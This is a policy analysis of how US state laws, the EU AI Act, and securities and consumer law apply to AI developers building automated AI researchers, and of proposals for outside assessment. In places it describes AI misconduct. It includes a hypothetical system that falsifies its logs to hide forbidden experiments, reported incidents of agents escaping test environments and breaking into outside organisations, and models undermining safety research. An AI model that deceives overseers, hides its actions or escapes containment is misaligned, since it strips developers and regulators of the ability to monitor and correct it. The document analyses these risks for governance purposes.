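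OpenAI made part of this choice in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53. The framework lists self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control of a model, but none of its three risk tiers for loss of control mentions AI research. The High and Critical levels for self-improvement are in the separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI also uses for practices that go beyond its legal duties. If OpenAI ignored its Critical level, it could therefore argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy, not the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

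OpenAI also applies the legal framework to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. It doesn't say which cases. An automated researcher with access to the company's code and computing power is an obvious candidate, but an outsider can't tell from this wording whether OpenAI would include it.

The framework is also firmer about release than about development. OpenAI says that if a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. It says a model with acceptable risk may go on to further development and internal use, but it does not specify what happens to development when the risk is too high. If OpenAI wrote its promise to slow or stop into the legal framework, breaking that promise would become punishable, at least until OpenAI changed the framework.

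### Use inside the company

The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company that uses its automated researcher only internally has not deployed it, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report.

The company must send state officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", normally every three months. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. The company can propose a different schedule, but New York and Illinois officials have to agree to it. Officials must restrict access to the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. California's legislators originally planned to make companies publish information about these assessments,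 but dropped the requirement in late amendments.

Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a company that made none would have nothing to summarise. It might be breaking its own framework, which has to describe how it assesses risks from internal use, but officials would have to notice the missing summary and ask why.

A company must also report serious incidents involving a model it hasn't released. The laws cover theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of the model, if it leads to death or injury. They also cover harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

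These definitions leave out some alarming events. If agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but injured nobody and caused only modest damage, their developer would probably have to report it only if the agents had also deceived the developer to get around its controls. If they had escaped through a gap in those controls without deceiving the developer, it might not have to report the incident.

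### A worked case for March 2028

Suppose OpenAI finishes its automated researcher on 6 March 2028, and staff in California, New York and Illinois start using it. The company last sent summaries to the states on 31 January. On 20 March, staff discover that the system has been falsifying its logs to hide experiments they had forbidden, and they conclude that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

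| Date | What OpenAI must do | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Nothing | Nobody outside the company |
| 23 March | Report the deception | Officials in New York and Illinois |
| 4 April | Report the deception | Officials in California |
| 30 April | Send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Officials in all three states, in confidence |
| Around 1 January 2029 | Nothing | The public, if the states' yearly reports include the incident in their anonymous totals |

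If the system had behaved well, OpenAI's only duties would have been those listed for 30 April. Its summary might have revealed a good deal, because it is hard to explain a system's risks without describing what it can do. But OpenAI would not have had to report how many projects the system had completed, how often people had helped it, or whether it met the company's definition of an automated researcher.

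The public might get an earlier hint if OpenAI had to change its safety framework to allow the new system. If it made a material change on 6 March, it would have to publish the new version and explain the change by 5 April.

Suppose the automated researcher designs a better model, which OpenAI releases on 1 September. By that day, OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report on the new model, covering its intended uses, any restrictions and the results of risk assessments. OpenAI would not have to disclose that another AI system had done most of the research. The public could therefore use the automated researcher's work for months while OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal that the researcher existed.

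OpenAI would probably announce its success anyway, as it did with the research intern, but these laws would leave it free to stay silent.

### Misleading statements and whistleblowers

The state laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its safety framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

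These rules cover only some of what a company might say about an automated researcher. The AI laws don't forbid exaggerating a system's abilities, though securities law might, so they wouldn't apply if OpenAI falsely claimed that its system could finish most three-month projects alone. They do cover misleading statements about catastrophic risk, such as a claim that OpenAI's monitors would catch any attempt by the system to escape when they had often failed in tests.

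The laws may also apply when a company understates what a model can do. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards for models that can automate research, and the company says a model is below that threshold when its own tests show otherwise. The company would then be misleading people about its compliance with the framework. But most thresholds depend on the company's judgment, so it could often defend a doubtful rating as reasonable.

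California and Illinois protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents are covered. A safety researcher who finds that monitoring has failed would qualify, but an engineer who sees the same evidence while training a model might not. General whistleblower laws, which both statutes leave in place, might still protect that engineer.

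The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. In Illinois, it also covers reports to the state's emergency management agency. It does not cover reports to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California removed contractors from the protection before passing SB 53, and the final RAISE Act left out whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

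An employee who wanted to reveal that people had secretly done half the automated researcher's work would get little help from these AI laws. The company would have misled the public about its progress, but the employee would not be reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the laws themselves.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it is following the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements.

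The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full versions of documents that the company published with redactions. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can forbid copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

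This lets an outside auditor check some of what companies now say about themselves. If OpenAI's framework required a risk assessment before staff used a new model extensively, the auditor could ask for the assessment of the automated researcher and check whether it was dated before staff started using the system. If the assessment was missing or late, the auditor would have to describe that deviation.

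The auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules, not whether the rules are good. A vague framework is easier to comply with, so the audits could give companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer. The auditor also has no duty to establish whether the company has met a research goal.

The audits may start too late to help hold OpenAI to its target date. The law requires a company to hire an auditor each year from 2028, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If OpenAI hired its first auditor in December 2028, the public might not see a report until well into 2029.

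### The EU and the research exemption

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to Georgetown's CSET, their makers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. They must report serious incidents without undue delay. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in any of the three states.

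A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. If a company follows the Code, regulators presume that it complies with the Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that signatories write a safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report that shows how they applied it. Every signatory must consider four risks, one of which is loss of control. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that may lead to systemic risks, so it comes closer than the state laws to treating automated research as a danger.

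But the Act excludes models that a company develops solely for research until it puts them on the market or into service. A developer could argue that this exclusion clearly covers an automated researcher, because research is all it does. A regulator could answer that the system is part of commercial production, like a machine that makes car parts. A recital to the Act, which guides how courts interpret it, offers some support for the regulator's view, because it exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A system that designs the next version of ChatGPT may well be essential to a product.

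The Commission is already dealing with a similar dispute. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to makers of advanced models covered security, external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

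The Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

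The Commission's argument is easier to make about a model that a company is preparing to sell than about an automated researcher that it never planned to release. The company has to assess a model's risks before releasing it, and an escape during testing is evidence that the assessment was poor. A win for the Commission would therefore not settle whether the Act covers OpenAI's 2028 system if it stays in-house, but a loss would make it much harder to argue that the Act covers it.

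### The complaint against OpenAI in California

In February 2026, within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53 and "could owe millions in fines". Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, describes the dispute. The model was OpenAI's first release after the law's transparency rules took effect. OpenAI had not changed its safety policy, but the law now required the company to follow it. The policy was ambiguous, and people argued online about what it required because there was no trusted body to decide.

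Ball took no position on whether OpenAI had broken the law, since he was advising an organisation that was writing a report on SB 53. The Midas Project could publicise its complaint, but only the attorney general can sue OpenAI for the penalty. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so they would reach "millions" only if there had been several violations.

In this case, OpenAI had released the model publicly, so The Midas Project could compare it with OpenAI's published policy. If OpenAI broke that policy while using an unreleased automated researcher, a watchdog would have little to compare with it unless an employee came forward.

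### Whether light duties are enough

Ball argues for leaving the details to companies. He doubts that officials could design good safety standards for a field changing so quickly, and thinks bad ones could make AI development less safe. More capable AI will also change which safeguards are possible and necessary, so a safeguard prescribed by law may soon be out of date. If the law instead requires companies to write down their own rules and follow them, they can revise those rules as they learn.

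The history of safety frameworks gives this argument some support. Anthropic knows its models better than any legislator does, yet even it found that its tests could not clearly show whether some models had crossed a threshold. If a 2023 law had required those tests, companies might still have to run them.

But a government doesn't need to know how to make an automated researcher safe before asking how much research it does, how often people intervene and how many of its results turn out to be wrong. The answers would help officials decide whether they need stricter rules. Ball himself wants outside bodies to check companies' safety claims, and suggests that they could also report to the government on the effects of automated research. He compares the current system to a law that makes a retailer publish its income without an auditor checking the figure.

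As of December 2026, neither the state laws nor the EU AI Act requires companies to report progress towards a capability goal. California's legislators wrote in the preamble to SB 53 that laws were needed "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research", but the duties they created concern catastrophic risks, safety frameworks and incidents. OpenAI has called for a legal duty to track progress publicly.

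A reporting duty would also have problems. Companies might adjust their work to improve the figures they report. A measure chosen in 2026 could be useless by 2028, just as METR's time horizon is already useless for tasks longer than 16 hours. The most informative figures could also help a company's rivals.

New York may have the most practical way around these problems, because the office that enforces the RAISE Act can consider new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could ask each large developer for a confidential quarterly report on how many research tasks of three days or more its agents attempted, how many they completed without help, and how many results held up when checked later. When the tasks became too easy, the office could change the rule without waiting for legislators to amend the law.

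A developer might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that progress in research isn't a catastrophic risk. The office could reply that its power covers information that helps safety, and that people are less likely to notice a model evading control when AI does more of the work. The rule would also cover only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, SB 53 has no such express limit, so a company that kept its automated researcher entirely in California would still have to give that state its summaries but could avoid New York's rule.

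## Liability for misleading statements to investors and the public

Older laws on securities fraud and deceptive advertising prohibit a company from exaggerating what its automated researcher can do, which the AI laws do not. The older laws mainly protect people who spent money because of the claim. Under US law, OpenAI would face little risk for simply missing its March 2028 date, because an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not fraud. Announcing that it has reached a goal is riskier, because its own records could be evidence that the announcement was false.

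### What a securities fraud claim requires

The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. An investor who sues under it must prove that:

- the company said something false, or left out a fact that made its words misleading, on a matter important to a reasonable investor;
- the speaker knew this or was reckless about it;
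- the statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security;
- the investor relied on it;
- the investor lost money;
- the misstatement caused the loss.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate Rule 10b-5. OpenAI could build its automated researcher in secret without violating the rule, as long as the omission didn't make its other statements misleading.

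Investors must also give specific reasons to suspect dishonesty before they can see the company's internal documents. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), dishonesty must be at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. This is a serious obstacle because the best evidence about an automated researcher is in the developer's own task records.

Regulators have less to prove than private investors who sue. The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, and it can bring some charges for carelessness alone. New York's attorney general can sue over misleading statements to investors without proving intent.

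### Forecasts, opinions and vague optimism

In 1995 Congress gave companies a "safe harbor" from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, meaning statements about plans or future results. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

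The safe harbor covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. OpenAI was a private company in October 2025, so it can't use the safe harbor for its goals. It could still use an older judge-made doctrine, which also applies to IPOs. Under that doctrine, specific warnings can make it unreasonable for an investor to rely on a forecast.

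Opinions get some protection too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, or if it hides facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. In the court's example, a company says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

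Courts also dismiss claims over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable investors don't rely on it. Elon Musk's remark that "We are in the Singularity" would make a poor basis for a lawsuit because nobody could say what would prove it false.

### OpenAI's goal and its claim of success

The table applies these tests to OpenAI's October 2025 goal of building a research intern and to its September 2026 statement that it had done so.

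| Test | The goal | The claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | A future plan | Present fact, with some judgment about what counts as an intern |
| Safe harbor | Unavailable, because OpenAI was private | Unavailable for the same reason, and because it isn't a forecast |
| Effect of hedging | Strong, since Altman said "We may totally fail" | Weak, since a warning about the future can't excuse a false report about the present |
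| What would make it misleading | OpenAI's leaders didn't believe in the plan or knew the date was impossible | The system couldn't do the tasks, or the measurements didn't support the claim |
| Best evidence | What the leaders believed in 2025 | Task records from 2026 |

The claim of success carries more legal risk than the goal because an investor could check it against records of what the system did. To challenge the goal, the investor would need evidence such as an internal message in which Altman or Pachocki admitted that the date was unachievable.

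Still, the claim would be hard to prove false, because OpenAI said only that an intern "can" do such tasks and did not specify a success rate. Even a system that usually failed at the longest tasks would fit that description.

An investor would have a stronger argument that OpenAI told a half-truth. Readers could reasonably assume that its measurements covered tasks lasting a few days, but it reported success rates only for tasks up to eight hours long. If OpenAI knew from unpublished records that agents almost always failed at longer tasks, even with human help, the announcement could be misleading under *Omnicare*. OpenAI would reply that it had disclosed how much people helped and had called its results preliminary.

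Rule 10b-5 applies to private share sales as well as public ones. Theranos, a blood-testing startup, never listed on a stock exchange, but the SEC charged it with fraud in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder of defrauding investors. But private buyers have a harder time proving that they relied on a misleading statement. In an efficient public market, courts presume that investors relied on the share price and that the price reflected the company's public statements. A private buyer normally has to show that a particular statement influenced the purchase. A large investor who also saw OpenAI's confidential data might struggle to show that it invested because of a blog post.

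A buyer can recover only the loss that the misleading statement caused. Suppose a fund bought $10 million of OpenAI shares because of the September announcement, and the shares fell by 30% after the truth came out. If two-thirds of that fall came from a general decline in AI shares, the fund could recover about $1 million. If the shares had risen instead, the fund would probably recover nothing, even if the announcement was a lie.

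### Claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

OpenAI's October goal probably falls outside these rules because it described internal research plans and offered nothing for sale. The same is largely true of its September report. But OpenAI's essay for businesses, which repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, is much closer to advertising. Even an accurate figure could mislead customers who mistook running time for output. The caveats in the original report would help OpenAI's defence only if customers were likely to see them.

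Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but state laws often let them. In California, they must show that they lost money or property because of the deception. The state's courts also define commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, although they were not ordinary product advertisements.

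### Tesla's promises

Tesla is the closest precedent for a company that sets dates for ambitious technology. In October 2016 it announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and Musk said one would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, a deadline Tesla missed.

Shareholders have had little success suing over this kind of promise. In September 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans, though she let the shareholders amend their complaint. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Tesla's goal of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. The shareholders alleged that Tesla's leaders knew production was badly behind, but the court held that the safe harbor covered both the goal and Tesla's statements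 that it was "on track". If OpenAI were already a listed company, it could make the same argument about its claim of "strong progress" towards its March 2028 goal.

Customers have got further. In August 2025 another federal judge in California let buyers of Tesla's self-driving package sue as a group. A central issue was whether the cars already had the hardware needed to drive themselves, a question of present fact. She did not decide whether Tesla had deceived the buyers.

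California's Department of Motor Vehicles also acted against Tesla for using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which the department considered misleading for cars that needed an attentive driver. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had broken the law and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days. The department dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla changed its marketing. The process took more than three years from the first complaint, and Tesla was not fined.

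### Companies that overstated their AI

Regulators have been quicker to act against companies that claimed their AI could already do something it could not.

| Company | What it claimed | What the agency alleged or found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its machine learning used clients' data to help choose investments | It lacked the ability it described | $225,000 settlement with the SEC, 2024 |
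| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human intervention | SEC settlement without a fine, 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed purchases without people | Contractors did almost all the work | The SEC and prosecutors charged its founder in 2025 |
| DoNotPay, a legal service | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It hadn't tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 settlement with the FTC, finalised in 2025 |
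| Workado, a maker of AI-detection software | Its detector was 98% accurate | Accuracy was 53% on general text | FTC order without a fine, 2025 |

The Presto and Nate cases are the most relevant to automated research because people were doing work that investors thought a machine was doing. If a company announced in 2028 that its system completed research projects alone while its staff were rewriting most of the experiments, regulators could make a similar case. OpenAI's September report is different because OpenAI disclosed that agents still needed a lot of help.

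The DoNotPay case would matter if OpenAI sold its system to customers as a substitute for a human researcher. Before making that claim, OpenAI would need evidence comparing the system's work with a person's, and records of how long the system ran would not be enough.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has completed a stock-market listing, and OpenAI has not. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October, contains the prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares. A week later Anthropic amended the filing to add third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Trading began on 19 November. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut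 after record IPO*, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had raised in June. The underwriters also bought extra shares, bringing the total at closing to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion.

A company is more exposed to lawsuits over its prospectus than over a blog post. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, it can be liable for an important misstatement in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, even if the mistake was honest. Buyers usually don't have to prove that they relied on the misstatement. The safe harbor for forecasts doesn't apply.

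The offering price limits the damages. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). If they were worth $60 when investors sued, someone who had bought at $97.17 could claim at most $23 a share (the $83 offering price minus $60), not the full loss of $37.17. Anthropic could reduce this further by proving that the misstatement did not cause part of the fall.

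In its S-1, Anthropic describes automated research as both a plan and a danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the company's core business plan. On that reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

The dangers appear in the prospectus's risk factors, the section that lists what could go wrong. Anthropic warned that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If misaligned, those models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a related warning that flaws could compound over successive versions of Claude. Anthropic also said that agents might work too fast for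 people to monitor, and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Investors therefore got a franker account of automated research than any AI law required Anthropic to publish. But securities law encourages companies to warn about everything, because each warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them. Anthropic's risk factors fill about 94 pages. Mills called them unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

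A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Federal appeals judges in California have allowed suits against Alphabet and Facebook on this ground. Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". METR's outside assessment, published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, found that progress on well-specified tasks had already accelerated. An investor might have an argument if the prospectus mentioned only a possible future acceleration. That argument would be weak if the final prospectus disclosed what Anthropic had measured, and METR's findings would help Anthropic in any case because they were public. An investor who lost money would also have to explain why faster progress had made the shares less valuable.

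### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion, confidentially filed its own draft for an IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The company said then that it had not decided when to list (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). By late October, observers expected it to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

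The public therefore can't yet see how OpenAI describes the 2028 goal to securities regulators. OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If it lists in 2027, it will have to decide whether to include the March 2028 date in a document that carries strict liability and has no safe harbor. It could keep the date and add specific warnings, or leave it out and describe automated research in general terms. If it stated as fact that it had already built a research intern, it would need to be much surer of its evidence than it was for a blog post.

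Outsiders may also learn from the SEC's review of draft filings, in which staff can ask a company to support a claim or explain a term. The SEC publishes this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. If the staff ask OpenAI how it measured its research intern, the public will eventually be able to read the answer.

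### Who is left out

Securities law protects people who buy shares and consumer law protects people who buy products, but someone harmed by an unsafe automated researcher may have bought neither. Direct Message News made this complaint about Anthropic's prospectus, writing that "Nobody asked the rest of us" even though the law required the company to warn investors.

The gap in liability is widest for safety promises. If OpenAI secretly kept training a model after promising to stop, and the training succeeded, its shares might rise and shareholders would have no loss to sue over. They could sue if a disaster later exposed the broken promise and the share price collapsed, but only after the harm had happened.

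These laws also give a company a reason to make vaguer promises. OpenAI's original description of its 2028 goal is easier to test than "strong progress" on automating research, so a cautious lawyer would prefer the vaguer phrase. But the law partly rewards detail in claims about the present. A company that publishes its failures and explains its methods is harder to accuse of telling a half-truth, as OpenAI's disclosures about human help show.

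### Whether OpenAI owes a duty to the public

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Under Delaware law, this requirement does not give the directors a duty to members of the public.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Once a company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. A listing would let many more investors bring such a case against OpenAI. They would seldom win, because courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest and have not acted irrationally.

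OpenAI gave stronger undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, in October 2025 so that they would not oppose its restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the operating company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee at the foundation oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and can require protective measures, including halting a release.

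These undertakings give the attorneys general, but not ordinary citizens, a basis to act if OpenAI puts profit ahead of safety. They don't oblige OpenAI to build an automated researcher by March 2028, so they are of little use if it misses the date. They could matter much more if OpenAI broke its promise to slow or stop. An attorney general could ask what the safety committee knew about a dangerous system, what measures it required and whether the company obeyed. OpenAI might object that halting a release is different from halting internal research. But the committee also oversees development, so the attorney general would have good grounds to reply that the committee could not ignore an automated researcher just because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

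## Independent assessment and government tracking

An attorney general could act on a broken safety promise only after someone discovered that OpenAI had broken it, and the evidence would be in the company's own records. Several proposals would let outsiders check such records regularly. They differ on who would check them, who would see the results, and whether bad results would have consequences.

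### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026, three months before it announced its research intern, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which outsiders would track progress towards RSI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier AI models. The tracking would work like this:

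1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it funding, the power to hire quickly, and access to secure computers.
2. CAISI develops ways to measure RSI, working with developers, academics and national security agencies.
3. CAISI sets standards for outside assessors and certifies those that meet them.
4. Developers above a certain capability threshold send CAISI their own measurements of RSI.
5. Certified assessors periodically check these measurements using CAISI's methods. They also examine the company's security, its monitoring, and any highly capable models it uses internally.
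6. The findings go to CAISI, which helps policymakers judge whether safeguards are keeping pace.

These checks could cover an automated researcher that OpenAI never released, which the state laws would let the company keep secret. OpenAI also proposes a yearly audit, similar to the one Illinois will require, and a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. That evaluation would not apply to a system kept inside the company.

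CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". If it missed an evaluation deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Developers would have to publish the findings of these evaluations and explain how they responded. OpenAI doesn't propose publishing the findings of the periodic assessments, so the public might never learn what an assessor concluded about the 2028 system.

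Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, went further on 9 September, three days after the company announced its intern. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane wrote that if a developer couldn't meet a bar without slowing the growth of its models' capabilities, it should put meeting the bar first. But Lehane didn't propose a particular bar or say who would order a developer to stop.

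Lehane also supports requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model breaks into its systems during testing and gains access to protected material. This would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which developers might not have to report under the state laws.

### Auditors, officials and industry totals

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball proposes having private bodies verify that AI developers are keeping their public safety and security promises, with a federal agency overseeing those bodies. His model is financial audit, in which a company prepares its accounts and a private auditor checks them against principles written by a private nonprofit that the SEC oversees. Ball prefers private bodies because governments struggle to recruit experts and buy technology.

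Financial audits are fairly cheap. Ball puts the average fee at less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue, a figure he got from OpenAI's Codex and roughly checked with web searches. At that rate, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay less than $20 million a year. AI verification could cost more, because financial auditors follow agreed accounting principles, while nobody has agreed how to count a human intervention in an agent's work.

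Ball's plan could start without a new law. An insurer could agree to cover some of a developer's legal liability only if the developer passed verification. The insurer would lose money if the developer caused harm, so it would have reason to want strict checks. But it would have no reason to care whether OpenAI finished its automated researcher on time, so this approach is better for checking the safety conditions than the research goal.

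Ball warns that verifiers could become too friendly with the industry, reduce their work to box-ticking, or charge fees that keep new companies out. He discloses a small stake in an AI insurance startup and an unpaid advisory role at a verification institute.

The policy analyst Fatima Faisal Khan asks whether private assessors are necessary. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, compares the plan to FedRAMP, a federal programme that uses approved private firms as assessors. Using private firms makes sense when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Ball's point about recruitment is a real difficulty for direct government assessment, but private assessors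 would also have to compete with AI companies for the same experts.

If governments collected figures in confidence and published only industry totals, as Chan and colleagues suggest, the public would see the general trend but could miss a company that was far ahead. If AI completed 30% of long research tasks without help at four companies and 80% at a fifth, the public would see only the average of 40% and couldn't tell whether any company had built an automated researcher. Officials would know from the individual reports, but confidentiality rules might prevent them from saying so.

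### What outside reviewers have checked at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a questionable decision that it hasn't could prevent a review.

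The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand a review even if these conditions aren't met. It had not demanded one for the August 2026 report, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust should at least demand one next time.

In a required review, the reviewer receives an almost complete version of the report and has 30 days to comment publicly on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. But the reviewer can't stop a project, because Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decisions.

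METR has done several reviews under voluntary agreements with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about the model, and METR examined the survey questions as well as the published summary. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined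 as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 49% would give the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them before reporting this. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It considered this a significant problem with the report and expected Anthropic to correct the summary.

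METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion because METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anyone who read only Anthropic's report would have learned the right conclusion but not how weak the evidence for it was.

The review also showed some limits of voluntary checking. METR worked on it from 6 March to 27 April, by which time Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, that the review didn't cover. A review of an automated researcher could also be out of date by the time it appeared. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it removed nothing from the text, but METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

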